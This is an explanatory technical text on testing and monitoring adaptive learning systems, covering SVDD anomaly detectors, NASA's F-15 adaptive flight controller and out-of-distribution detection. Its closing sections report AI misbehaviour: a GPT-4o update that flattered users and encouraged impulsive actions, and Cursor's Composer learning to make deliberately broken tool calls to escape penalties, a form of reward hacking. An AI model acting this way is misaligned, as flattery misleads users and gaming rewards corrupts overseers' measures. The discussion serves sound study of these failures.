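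People's time was a tighter constraint in testing the Remote Agent. Smith and colleagues had automated much of their testing, but running and analysing 289 cases still took six work-weeks, or about 50 minutes per case. They spent most of that time interpreting results and revising the cases whenever the planner's model changed. An adaptive system could take even longer to test, since the tester has to work out both what the system did and what it had learned by then.

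Validation is probably the hardest part of the work to reduce. It needs real runs, ideally including the dangerous ones that engineers use a simulator to avoid. They can test parts of the simulator separately, for example by measuring a jammed flap in a wind tunnel, but the parts may interact differently in the air. Flights of NASA's modified F-15 revealed a mismatch with simulation. Each change to the aircraft, the customers or the learner can also move the system into conditions where nobody has checked the simulator, so engineers have to repeat part of the validation.

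## Experiments with detectors of unfamiliar inputs

People can simulate only the failures they have thought of. Many anomaly detectors need only data from normal operation, because they learn the region these data occupy and flag anything outside it. Researchers at West Virginia University tested such a detector on a simulated version of NASA's adaptive flight controller. Others have since built detectors for image and text classifiers, with mixed results.

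### A filter on each side of the learner

Menzies and Pecheur put one detector, the pre-filter, before the learner and another, the post-filter, after it. The learner adds a conclusion to each input, such as a class label or a correction to the controls, so the post-filter has more information to examine. For example, it could detect that an airspeed and a correction have never occurred together, even if each is ordinary on its own.

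The repair action that follows an alarm determines how many false alarms are tolerable. A learner loses very little by discarding one of the 20 frames in a second, but a false alarm that triggers the ejector seat destroys a working aircraft.

Liu and colleagues proposed a version of this arrangement for the flight controller. Detectors check the neural network's inputs and outputs, and a separate safety monitor keeps unsafe adjustments from reaching the controller.

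### The smallest sphere around normal data

The detector in their experiments uses support vector data description (SVDD), a method by Tax and Duin that trains on normal data only. In its simplest form, it finds the smallest sphere that contains every normal example. If the examples are xᵢ, the centre is a and the radius is R, the method minimises R² subject to

‖xᵢ − a‖² ≤ R² for every i.

In the solution, the sphere's centre is a weighted average of the examples, a = Σ αᵢxᵢ. The weights αᵢ are never negative and add up to 1, and most are zero. The examples with positive weights, called support objects, lie on the sphere's surface and determine its position and size. A new input z counts as familiar if its distance from the centre is at most the radius R.

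The one-weight learner's record contains only 0s and 10s, so its "sphere" is the interval from 0 to 10. The detector accepts a reading of 5, which is not in the record, and rejects 11. One faulty reading of 100 in the record would move the centre to 50, and the detector would then accept everything from 0 to 100. Engineers therefore have to remove faulty readings from the record before training.

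Normal data rarely fill a sphere. If an aircraft usually flies either low and slow or high and fast, a sphere around both groups may also include flying low and fast. Liu and colleagues bend the boundary with a Gaussian kernel, a measure of similarity between two inputs:

K(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / s²)

The kernel equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width s. It has the effect of placing the data in a space with many more dimensions, where the method again looks for the smallest sphere. In the original space, the surface of that sphere becomes a curved boundary, which can split into separate islands. The acceptance test becomes

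1 − 2 Σ αᵢK(z, xᵢ) + Σ αᵢαⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ R².

Only the middle term depends on z, so the test checks whether z is similar enough to the support objects. In the example, 0 and 10 each have a total weight of ½. With a width of s = 10, the detector still accepts a reading of 5, but with s = 3 it rejects 5 and almost everything else except the recorded values, and the record doesn't show which width is right.

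Engineers can loosen the test by accepting inputs that are somewhat further than R from the centre. Liu and colleagues note that a larger distance gives a rougher boundary and catches fewer outliers, and that engineers need to test each application enough to choose its threshold.

Finding the sphere is slow for large records because the time grows as the cube of the number of examples, n. Liu (2005), in *Validating a neural network-based online adaptive system*, reduced this to order n^(3/2) log n by splitting the data, solving each part and combining the results. For 800 examples, that is roughly 150,000 units of work instead of 512 million, ignoring constant factors. Standard SVDD also has to start again whenever new data arrive. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Fast Incremental SVDD Learning Algorithm with the Gaussian Kernel*, proposed a way to update the existing solution instead.

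### Two failures on a simulated F-15

Liu and colleagues trained the detector on 800 frames (40 seconds) of normal flight in an F-15 simulator. They then tested it on two runs of 200 frames (about ten seconds), each with a failure at frame 100. In one run, the left stabilator, a movable tail surface, jammed at 3 degrees. In the other, the right aileron, a wing surface that controls roll, lost half its area.

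The detector gave each frame a novelty score based on its distance from the boundary. The score rose after frame 100 in both runs. It rose more in the run with the damaged aileron, which Liu and colleagues consider the more serious failure, and many frames from that run fell outside the boundary.

They describe the detector as reasonably effective and accurate, but don't report how often it raised false alarms or missed failures. The test runs are also too short to establish a low false alarm rate, because together they contain only about 200 frames of normal flight. Even if the detector had raised no alarms on those frames, the 3/n rule would allow a false alarm rate of up to 1.5%, or one false alarm every 3.3 seconds. The evidence is weaker still because neighbouring frames resemble each other.

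Forty seconds is also a short sample of normal flying. If it contained no steep turns or turbulence, the detector might flag them even when nothing is wrong.

The choice of data probably made detection easier, because damage to a control surface directly changes three of the seven numbers in each frame. These three measure how far the aircraft's estimated handling differs from what the fixed network expects. Detecting the same damage in camera images would be much harder.

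### Monitoring the learner and its answers

The novelty score shows that something has changed but not whether the learner is adapting successfully. Liu and colleagues therefore added a stability monitor based on Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function assigns each state of a system a number V, which is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and never increases as the system runs. If such a function exists, a system that starts close enough to the desired state will stay near it.

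The monitor calculates four similar functions while the network learns. They compare distances inside the network with distances in the data, which shows how well the network represents the data it is receiving. The functions spiked at frame 100 in both runs. After the stabilator jammed, they fell close to zero within about 50 frames, or 2.5 seconds, but they took longer after the aileron damage.

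This comes closer to showing whether the controller would adapt fast enough to save the aircraft, but a small V shows only that the learner fits its data. For the one-weight learner, let V be the squared difference between each new reading and the weight w before it updates. If the readings jump from 0 to 20 and stay there, V falls towards zero as w approaches 20, even though w passed the safety limit of 3.5 at the first step. If the readings climb by 0.5 a step, V levels off at 6.25 because the learner never catches up. The monitor can therefore tell whether the learner has caught up, but engineers still have to check whether the system is safe.

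Liu's dissertation adds a validity index, which measures confidence in each of the network's outputs using statistics collected during learning. In the F-15 experiments, the index indicated where the network fitted poorly because data were sparse or learning was inadequate. After a sudden failure, however, the index may stay high in conditions where the network learned from plenty of data before the aircraft's handling changed.

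Liu, Cukic and colleagues (2006), in *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller*, use the stability monitor for a network that trains on every frame as it arrives, because the monitor responds quickly. They use the validity index for a network that collects frames in a buffer before training.

### The burden of false alarms

At 20 frames a second, a 1% false alarm rate means one false alarm every five seconds. Suppose a real failure occurs once in 1,000 flight hours. In that time, the detector would check 72 million frames and raise about 720,000 false alarms. Pilots would probably stop paying attention to the alarms long before the real failure. Getting down to one false alarm per real failure would require a false alarm rate of one in 72 million frames, far lower than a test of a few hundred frames can establish.

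One way to reduce false alarms is to wait and see whether the unfamiliar data persist. *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* distinguishes brief disturbances from failures by how long the data remain unfamiliar and how unfamiliar they are. If false alarms were independent from frame to frame, requiring three flagged frames in a row would reduce them from one every five seconds to one every 14 hours, and would delay detection by only a tenth of a second.

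Real disturbances, such as gusts, usually last longer than one frame. Suppose the detector still flags 1% of normal frames overall, but once it flags one frame, it has a 90% chance of flagging the next. Three flagged frames in a row then occur about once a minute. To get back to one false alarm every 14 hours, the engineers would have to require 67 flagged frames in a row, which delays the alarm by 3.3 seconds. They can shorten the delay for serious failures by letting a very high novelty score trigger the alarm immediately.

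Similar detectors monitor computer networks for attacks. In *Adaptive SVDD-based Learning for False Alarm Reduction in Intrusion Detection*, Kenaza, Labed and colleagues observe that researchers usually evaluate these detectors over a short period and ignore changes in the monitored environment. Such tests may underestimate the false alarm rate of a detector that has to work for years.

### When the filter blocks what the learner needs

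An adaptive controller is meant to cope with unfamiliar conditions, so a pre-filter that rejects unfamiliar data can stop it from learning when learning matters most. In the F-15 simulation, the online network has to learn the same changes in handling that raise the novelty score. If the pre-filter had blocked every frame outside the boundary, the network would have received much less information about the damaged aileron.

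Blocking was safe in an earlier example, where the one-weight learner stopped learning but stayed within its limit. A damaged aircraft may not stay safe if its controller stops adapting.

#### Blocking only brief disturbances

*Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* proposes that the filter keep brief disturbances away from the network but let persistent failures through. This works if the filter can quickly tell the two apart. In the simulation, the network adapted to a jammed stabilator in 2.5 seconds. With the 3.3-second wait calculated above, it would still have no data about the failure at that point. Storing the frames during the wait and then releasing them all would preserve the data, but the controller would still start learning late.

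#### Letting the learner train but limiting its influence

Engineers can also let all the data reach the learner and check its output instead. If the validity index is low, a simpler controller could fly the aircraft until the learner has adapted. But the simpler controller would have to be able to fly a damaged aircraft.

In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) studied networks that advise drones how to turn to avoid collisions. For 125 regions of inputs, they proved that the network always gives the right advice, and for another 52 they ruled out particular wrong advice. A guard would monitor the inputs in flight and trigger a fail-safe action whenever one falls outside the proven regions.

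These proofs apply to fixed weights. If the network keeps learning, somebody has to repeat them after each change or show that the change doesn't invalidate them. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest verifying adaptive parts while the system runs.

An engineer could also train a second copy of the learner on the unfamiliar frames while the first keeps flying. But the second copy would train only on readings that resulted from the first copy's commands, so it could still fail once it took control and its own commands affected the readings.

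#### Moving the boundary

If the detector also learns the new conditions, it stops flagging them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues propose such a detector for computer networks in *A Framework for Adaptive Anomaly Detection Based on Support Vector Data Description*. Their method separates changes caused by intense attacks from changes in normal behaviour, filters out most of those attacks and periodically retrains the detector on the remaining data.

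A moving boundary can miss a slow change. The distance detector described earlier flagged the drifting sensor at step 3, when the reading was more than 1 away from every recorded value. If the detector instead added every accepted reading to its record, it would never fire, because each new reading is only 0.5 above the last, and w would pass the safety limit at step 11. A second detector with a fixed boundary would catch the drift, but it would also bring back the repeated alarms that the moving boundary was meant to prevent.

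### Detectors for neural networks

Each of the seven numbers in a flight frame has a clear meaning, but the pixel distance between two photographs is a poor measure of whether they show the same kind of object. Researchers therefore often use the outputs or internal features of a trained neural network to judge whether an image is familiar.

In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a simple baseline that uses the classifier's own confidence. The classifier gives each class a raw score. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the largest is the confidence. The detector flags an input as unfamiliar if the confidence is below a threshold. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this baseline remains competitive with more complex methods.

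Softmax depends only on the differences between the raw scores. Suppose a classifier that knows only cats and dogs gives a photograph of a cat a score of 6 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", which makes its confidence 98%. An aeroplane that scores −1 for "cat" and −5 for "dog" fits both classes badly, but also gets a confidence of 98%. Later methods use the largest raw score or a combination of all the raw scores, which would separate these two images. They would not help if the aeroplane had features that gave it a high raw score for "cat".

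#### When likely does not mean familiar

A generative model learns the distribution of its training images and can calculate how likely a new one is under that distribution. Nalisnick and co-authors, among others, found that generative models can rate foreign images, meaning those from another source, as more likely than images of the kind they trained on, so using likelihood to detect foreign images can fail.

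A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose an image has 1,000 independent pixels whose brightness follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The most likely image is a uniform grey, with every pixel at 0. Its probability density is about 10^217 times that of a typical image from the model. But the model would practically never generate it, because many pixels nearly always differ from the mean. A detector that flags only unlikely images would accept the grey one.

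Li and colleagues also show that a better model of normal data can be a worse detector. In their example, normal readings have a mean of 0, foreign readings have a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1, so only high readings are suspicious. But an accurate model of the normal data gives −2 and 2 the same likelihood, so a detector that relies on this likelihood scores them as equally suspicious. It scores a random foreign reading as more suspicious than a random normal one about 85% of the time, a share known as the AUROC. Guessing would give 50%, and a detector that simply treats higher readings as more suspicious would give 92%.

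The same effect appeared in an experiment on the features of an image classifier. As Li and colleagues made their model of the normal features less accurate, it got steadily better at detecting foreign images.

#### Benchmark results

Li and colleagues tested several confidence-based methods on 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They set each threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, but on average over 60% of unfamiliar images passed too. With these thresholds, a camera system that processes 20 images a second would raise a false alarm about once a second and miss most unfamiliar images.

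The results for text were worse. A language model called BART classified whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and was right 96.3% of the time on familiar data. With thresholds set in the same way, more than 95% of the examples from SNLI, an unfamiliar data set, went unflagged, as did more than 92% from another. Flagging 5% of examples at random would let 95% through. SNLI poses the same task with different sentences, so BART may have classified many of its examples correctly, in which case failing to flag them would do little harm.

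### Whether detectors answer the right question

Li and colleagues argue that small improvements won't solve the problem, because these detectors don't measure whether an input comes from a new source. Confidence-based methods measure whether the classifier is unsure which known class to choose, while feature-based methods measure whether an input's internal features are far from those of the training data.

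In one experiment, a network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks was given pictures of dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs, so their features overlapped heavily. A detector based on distances between features had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Detectors can also mistake familiar images for unfamiliar ones when the images contain several objects. Such images lower the classifier's confidence, and confidence-based methods separated them from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

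A better distance measure can't recover information that the features don't contain. To estimate how much was missing, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on the features of both familiar and foreign images, though a real detector wouldn't have the foreign images to train on. On a difficult set of foreign images, the classifier's error (1 minus the AUROC) was over 5% even with the largest network's features.

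They also tested common remedies:

- **Training on foreign examples.** Teaching a network to be unsure about a set of foreign images improved detection in most tests. But it also reduced accuracy by over 10% on altered versions of familiar images.
- **Adding a class for everything else.** One network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "everything else". It then identified bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines.
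- **Measuring uncertainty about the weights.** This worked less well as the amount of normal data increased, because the network became more certain of its weights. An adaptive system collects data throughout its life, so a detector of this kind may get weaker in use.

The criticism is strongest when engineers don't know what the foreign inputs will be. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes work in which a model trained on images and text detected foreign images with over 90% accuracy, even when they closely resembled familiar ones. But the researchers had given the model the names of the foreign classes. An engineer who can list an aircraft's likely failures may be able to build a similarly effective detector for them, but that detector may still miss failures that nobody listed.

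Li and colleagues also ask whether detection is the right goal. If a hospital buys a new scanner, doctors would usually prefer a classifier that works on the new images to one that only flags them. The two goals can conflict. A network whose features ignore brightness can still recognise objects in the dark, but those features can't be used to detect the darkness. An adaptive system is meant to cope with change, so its engineers have to decide which changes it should handle and which should trigger an alarm.

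### Unfamiliar but safe, familiar but wrong

Hodge and colleagues use a traffic sign detector to show where errors can arise. A Chinese road sign is outside the conditions a European car is designed for. A rare European sign is within those conditions, but the training data may contain too few examples for the model to learn it. The training settings may also prevent the model from learning a sign. Of these signs, an unfamiliarity detector has the best chance of flagging the Chinese one. A detector that only compares new inputs with the training data will probably not flag a sign that the model failed to learn despite many training examples.

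They criticise researchers who treat "familiar" as if it meant "safe". A system that behaves correctly 99% of the time may still be unsafe, because the other 1% may include serious accidents.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs may miss most of a system's errors. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and the system gets 30 of those and 50 of the familiar ones wrong. The detector flags all 100 unfamiliar inputs, so it catches 30 of the 80 errors and raises 70 false alarms. A better measure of unfamiliarity wouldn't change these figures, so engineers also need to check the answers themselves, for example by comparing them with another sensor or with physical limits.

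Hodge and colleagues recommend stating requirements for a detector as numbers, such as a maximum false alarm rate at a given detection rate, instead of asking for "a robust detector". They also recommend monitoring over different periods, because a robot's inputs can change at once, as when the lights fail in a warehouse, or over weeks, as when plants grow on a farm. If engineers retrain the system in response to such a change, they may also have to retrain the detector and revise the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe enough to use.

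### Sorting cases before release

A detector can also help engineers decide what to test. Menzies and Pecheur show an example in which researchers drew a boundary around normal data from a flight simulator and compared it with data from five simulated failures. Most of the data from failure mode 5 fell inside the boundary, so they expect the learner to cope with it. Mode 2 was the most worrying because much of its data fell well outside. Engineers could therefore spend more time testing mode 2 in the simulator or on realistic hardware.

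They shouldn't skip mode 5, because the learner may still mishandle inputs that resemble normal data. Testing a random sample of familiar cases provides a check. By the 3/n rule, 300 independent runs without a failure would put an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate among such cases.

The detector would flag both realistic generated inputs that were missing from the record and impossible ones, so someone who knows the aircraft has to decide which to keep.

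Sorting shuffled records requires a detector that processes several frames together, because a detector that scores frames individually gives each frame the same score whatever their order.

Hodge and colleagues describe how detectors can also find gaps in the training data before release. Engineers can use the frequency of unfamiliar inputs in realistic tests to help decide whether a system is ready. For example, if a tenth of the test inputs are unfamiliar, the developers may need to collect more data or restrict where the system operates.

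The sorting can become outdated as an adaptive system learns. The learner may learn to handle a failure that was unfamiliar at release, or later data may overwrite its response to a case that the detector still classifies as familiar. Engineers can find out which has happened by rerunning the recorded and generated cases on a copy of the current learner.

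## Evidence from learning systems in use

In 2006 NASA froze part of an F-15's tail in flight to see whether an adaptive controller would restore normal handling. The test resembled the frozen-flap failure that Menzies and Pecheur had imagined and let engineers compare their predictions with a real aircraft's behavior. Companies have since released software that learns from its users, and some have described failures that their tests missed.

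### The controller on the F-15

*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes a controller built around a model of how a healthy aircraft should respond to the stick. The controller calculated which movements of the control surfaces should produce that response, and a conventional feedback loop corrected the remaining error. Three small neural networks then added corrections in pitch (nose up or down), roll (one wing up, the other down) and yaw (nose left or right). Each network multiplied its inputs by adjustable weights and added the results. The three networks had 23 weights in total.

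Liu and colleagues monitored a different network in their simulated detection experiments. Burken, Hanson and colleagues report in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that the project's first generation used a dynamic cell structure, while the 2006 flights tested a second generation that used the weighted sums described above. A detector that worked on the first design may not work on the second.

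The networks updated their weights 80 times a second. Each weight changed in proportion to the error multiplied by that weight's input, and a damping term limited its growth. To stop the networks from constantly adapting to small errors, the engineers gave each weight a dead zone, a range of errors that have no effect on it. They flew an undamaged aircraft through moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator and set each dead zone at 120% of the largest error they observed.

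Each dead zone allowed learning only when an error was larger than any in simulated normal flight, so it worked like an anomaly detector trained on synthetic data.

### Ratings from two pilots

The stabilators on the tail provide most of this aircraft's pitch and roll control. The flight computer froze the left one at trim, the position for steady flight, or at −2 or −4 degrees from trim. Moving the stick forwards or backwards then produced only half the usual pitching moment and rolled the aircraft faster than it pitched it.

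Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft, moved out of position on purpose, returned quickly and then tried to hold position precisely. They rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). Ratings below 4 count as good handling. The table gives their ratings for holding position.

| Left stabilator | Pilot A, no adaptation | Pilot A, with adaptation | Pilot B, no adaptation | Pilot B, with adaptation |
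|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 2 | – | 2 | – |
| Frozen at trim | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| Frozen at −2 degrees | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| Frozen at −4 degrees | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found no consistent improvement from adaptation. Pilot B's two ratings of 7 reflect a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections are out of phase with the aircraft's motion and sustain the oscillation. Pilot A did not have this problem in this task.

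Pitch control generally improved. With the stabilator frozen at −2 degrees, Pilot A said the aircraft felt less sluggish, which matched the measurements. The frequency at which the aircraft responded most strongly to pitch commands rose from about 2.1 to nearly 3 radians per second, and the unwanted roll near that frequency fell by about 30%.

*Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, reports that the pilots also tracked a target aircraft through a steep turn at three times normal gravity. In that task, adaptation made pitch oscillation worse for Pilot B. His rating, on a scale where higher numbers mean a stronger tendency to oscillate, rose from 2 to 5 with the stabilator frozen at trim and from 2 to 4 with it frozen at −2 degrees. This may explain why Bomben and colleagues conclude that the main problem was in pitch,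 while Bosworth and Williams-Hayes emphasise roll. Testing only one of the two tasks would have missed part of the problem.

### How well simulation predicted the flights

The engineers predicted the aircraft's response well. With the stabilator frozen at trim and no adaptation, the natural frequency of the pitching motion was 2.11 radians per second in flight and between 1.96 and 2.12 in simulation. The motion died away more slowly than expected, with damping of 0.43 in flight against 0.50 to 0.72 in simulation. Of the responses Bosworth and Williams-Hayes compared, the pitching caused by sideways stick movements matched the simulation least well.

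Predictions of the pilots' ratings were much less accurate. Bomben and colleagues used a formula that predicts a Cooper-Harper rating from an aircraft's measured response. With the stabilator frozen at trim and no adaptation, it predicted 6.5 to 7.7 from simulator data and 8.4 from flight data, but the pilots' ratings ranged from 3 to 6. The formula predicted worse handling than the pilots reported even with flight data, so a more accurate simulation would not have corrected the error.

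In a separate set of flights, the engineers tested a loss of stability by changing how the canards, small wings ahead of the main ones, responded to the aircraft's angle to the airflow. The effect was milder than the simulation had predicted, so they prepared software that could create larger failures. Bosworth reports in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* that adaptation raised the phase margin from 17 to 46 degrees in one of the severe cases. The phase margin is the extra lag, expressed as an angle, that the feedback loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable.

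Before each measurement, the pilot flew the same series of manoeuvres in the same order, ending with stick movements of increasing frequency. When the pilot repeated this last manoeuvre in the severe case, the network's weights kept changing and one reached its limit. The aircraft then followed its model more closely, but its safety margin at high frequencies shrank. Bosworth warns that further learning like this could eventually set off vibrations in the aircraft's structure.

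The margins were therefore measured under one input history. The seven stages in the series could have been run in 5,040 different orders. A sequence study in the simulator could have sampled these orders to show how much the margins depend on the input history.

### Why the controller did not correct the roll oscillation

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the weights recorded in flight into a model of the aircraft and changed them one at a time. They traced most of the unusual roll response to a weight in the pitch network that had grown to 0.33. Through this weight, the network used roll commands to reduce unwanted pitching. When they set the weight to zero, the roll response became normal, but the unwanted pitching returned.

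Changing a weight in the roll network from −0.15 to −0.5 also restored the roll response, with no apparent drawback. The learner never made this change because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, even while the aircraft was oscillating. The errors were small because formation flying mostly requires pitch corrections.

Burken and colleagues conclude that some dead zones based on a healthy aircraft were unsuitable for a damaged one. The dead zones were also badly matched to each other. In the roll network, one blocked almost every error and another let almost all of them through, so some weights adapted while others that should have balanced them did not change. A smaller dead zone would have let the network respond to the oscillation, but also adapt to errors that did not matter.

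#### The redesign

Another weakness of the original networks was that one of their inputs, the output of the feedback loop, depended on the same errors that drove the learning. The input and the error usually had the same sign, so the weight tended to grow in one direction. A delay of four to five frames (50 to 63 milliseconds) between the network and the flight computer added errors that no adaptation could remove, which made the weight grow further and could cause oscillations.

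Burken and colleagues removed this input and replaced the separate dead zones with one for each axis. For roll, they set the dead zone at an error of 2 degrees per second. They also slowed learning during large, rapid stick movements, made every weight decay towards zero, and used the aircraft's sideways slip to guide learning in yaw.

Replaying inputs recorded with the old controller through the new one showed that the smaller dead zone would pass more information to the network. But the replay could not show whether the oscillation would stop, because the recorded stick movements could not change in response to the new controller.

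In flight, the redesign cut the largest roll-rate error during side-to-side rolls from about 14 degrees per second to 7. The original controller had done no better than no adaptation. With the stabilator frozen at trim, the average rating for holding position was 4 without adaptation, 5 with the original controller and 3 with the new one. Burken and colleagues caution that they would need more ratings for a definitive result.

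### Limits that switched the network off

The networks ran on a single computer with no backup, so a fault could have sent an extreme command to the control surfaces. The engineers therefore set fixed limits on the aircraft's motion, position and controls, which Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009) list in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*. For example, the wider of two settings limited the roll rate to 300 degrees per second and the normal acceleration to between −2 and 5 g. If the aircraft crossed any limit, it returned to the conventional control laws.

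These limits acted as a crude anomaly detector with an automatic repair action, but they were too slow. In a simulated fault that suddenly pitched the aircraft upwards, the limits switched off the network at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. In a similar roll fault, the sideways acceleration was unacceptable but never reached its limit.

The engineers therefore added a floating limiter, which monitors how fast the network's command changes. It places a window around the command and moves the window slowly to follow it. The command can change freely inside the window. If the command reaches the edge, the limiter slows its changes and stops the network from learning. If the command stays at the edge for a tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll or yaw, the aircraft returns to conventional control. In simulation, the limiter reduced the peak in the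 pitch fault from 10.5 g to about 2.3 g.

Larson and colleagues tuned the limiter on synthetic data. They simulated each manoeuvre repeatedly, inserting an extreme command half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre gave 40 runs. If the load on any part of the aircraft exceeded 80% of that part's design limit, they did not fly that test unless they found that the scripted stick movements had contributed to the load. In those cases, they repeated the simulation with stick movements recorded from a human pilot.

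The recordings also helped when the limiter switched off the network too early. The synthetic data caused these false alarms because its scripted movements did not compensate for the aircraft's reduced stability. A human pilot had compensated for it in the recordings, so using them corrected the false alarms.

The limiter's settings depended on the type and size of the failure. The engineers could choose them because they selected each failure before switching it on, but nobody can choose settings in advance for unexpected damage. According to Bomben and colleagues, the limiter caused no unnecessary disengagements in normal flying and only a few in aggressive flying. It was not designed to detect small oscillations, and the roll errors during Pilot B's oscillation were too small even to trigger learning.

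### Two learners at the controls

The pilots were learning too. With the stabilator frozen at trim and the controller not adapting, Pilot A gave a rating of 5 for holding position on one flight and a better rating of 3 on a later flight. This two-point improvement from practice is larger than any that adaptation produced for him in formation, if his later rating is used as the baseline.

The pilots also moved the stick diagonally without realising it, which cancelled much of the unwanted roll. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes note that this linked the pitch and roll measurements and could have affected how the network adjusted its weights. Bosworth, in *F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System*, calls this an "interaction between pilot adaptation and system adaptation".

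Replays with fixed stick movements could not have exposed this interaction. Reordering the flights themselves would have been more useful. The pilots always flew with a failure without adaptation before flying with it, and they started with small failures for safety. Practice may therefore explain some of the apparent benefit of adaptation. Three failure sizes can be flown in six orders, but pilots cannot forget what they have learned, so each order needs a new pilot. Bomben and colleagues suggest using guest pilots who fly only with the larger failures.

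Simulation with a person at the controls had the best chance of exposing the interaction before flight, since both learners can respond to each other. NASA used such a simulator to tune much of the design, but the oscillation went undetected until flight. The simulator did not move, so the pilots could not feel the motion they were trying to correct. A computer model of a pilot could have tried thousands of flying styles, from gentle to aggressive, but it would probably have found this problem only if its designers had included a pilot who moves the stick diagonally and learns from practice. The engineers had not expected the real pilots to adapt as well as they did.

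A detector could have found the oscillation only after it started, and would have had to compare the pilot's stick movements with the aircraft's motion, because the roll errors alone looked normal. *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* (Jacklin, 2006) describes another monitor the project tested, which estimates confidence in the network from the variation in its weights. For a 2-degree stabilator failure, estimated confidence was high in pitch and the control errors were small. Neither result can be used to predict whether a pilot will start to oscillate in roll.

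### A chatbot update that pleased its users too much

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April, saw the problem by Sunday, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

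OpenAI retrained GPT-4o periodically, and the model did not learn while people used it. The April update was one of several in the year after its launch. During training, the model wrote responses, a set of reward signals scored them, and the training made high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how memory was used and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

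Before release, the updated model generally scored well on standard sets of questions, and a small group of users liked it in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the results. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it launched the model because of the positive response from users, a decision it later called wrong.

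A larger A/B test would not have shown that users were approving of the wrong thing. If 60% of users approve of a flattering answer and 50% approve of a candid one, a test with 10,000 users in each group would show the flattering version ahead by about 10 percentage points, with a standard error of only 0.7 points. Adding users would just make that result more certain. The training had also rewarded approval, so the test shared a bias with the process it was meant to check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that the update gave too much weight to short-term feedback.

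The A/B test used real inputs, so an unrealistic generator did not cause this failure, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the order of the training data did. Simulated conversations with angry or impulsive users could have revealed the problem if someone had measured sycophancy in the answers. The expert testers served as anomaly detectors, and their warning was correct, but OpenAI had no rule requiring it to act. It has since promised to block releases over such warnings even when the measured results look good.

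### Models updated within hours

Some products learn from their users much faster. Cursor, a program for writing code, has a feature called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit. The company's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) describes how it trains the model on whether users accept or reject these suggestions. Releasing a new version and collecting enough data for the next training step took between one and a half and two hours. (RL stands for reinforcement learning, which means training by reward.)

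In Cursor's example, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, its expected reward is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. Cursor reported that a newly trained model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, these two changes nearly cancel, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before and rejected far fewer.

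Testers have very little time to examine each version. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million in the two hours before the next version arrived. A fault affecting one request in a million would occur about 33 times in that period.

The main evidence about Tab comes from monitoring real use. Replaying old data is less helpful because Tab's training method needs responses from the current version. Monitoring detects only what it measures, so if a programmer accepts a suggestion that contains a subtle bug, the training counts it as a success.

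Cursor later used the same approach for Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) reports that Cursor had been discarding any example in which the model called a tool incorrectly. A broken call therefore carried no penalty, and the model learned to make one when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. A fixed set of recorded tasks might not have revealed the problem in advance, because the behaviour appeared only after further training on the faulty reward.

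### Replaying conversations before release

OpenAI has also tested new models on conversations that users had with earlier ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues remove the old model's last response from a real conversation and have the new model write another. They argue that ordinary safety tests cover too few situations, do not represent normal use and are easy for a model to recognise as tests. Using real conversations reduces all three problems.

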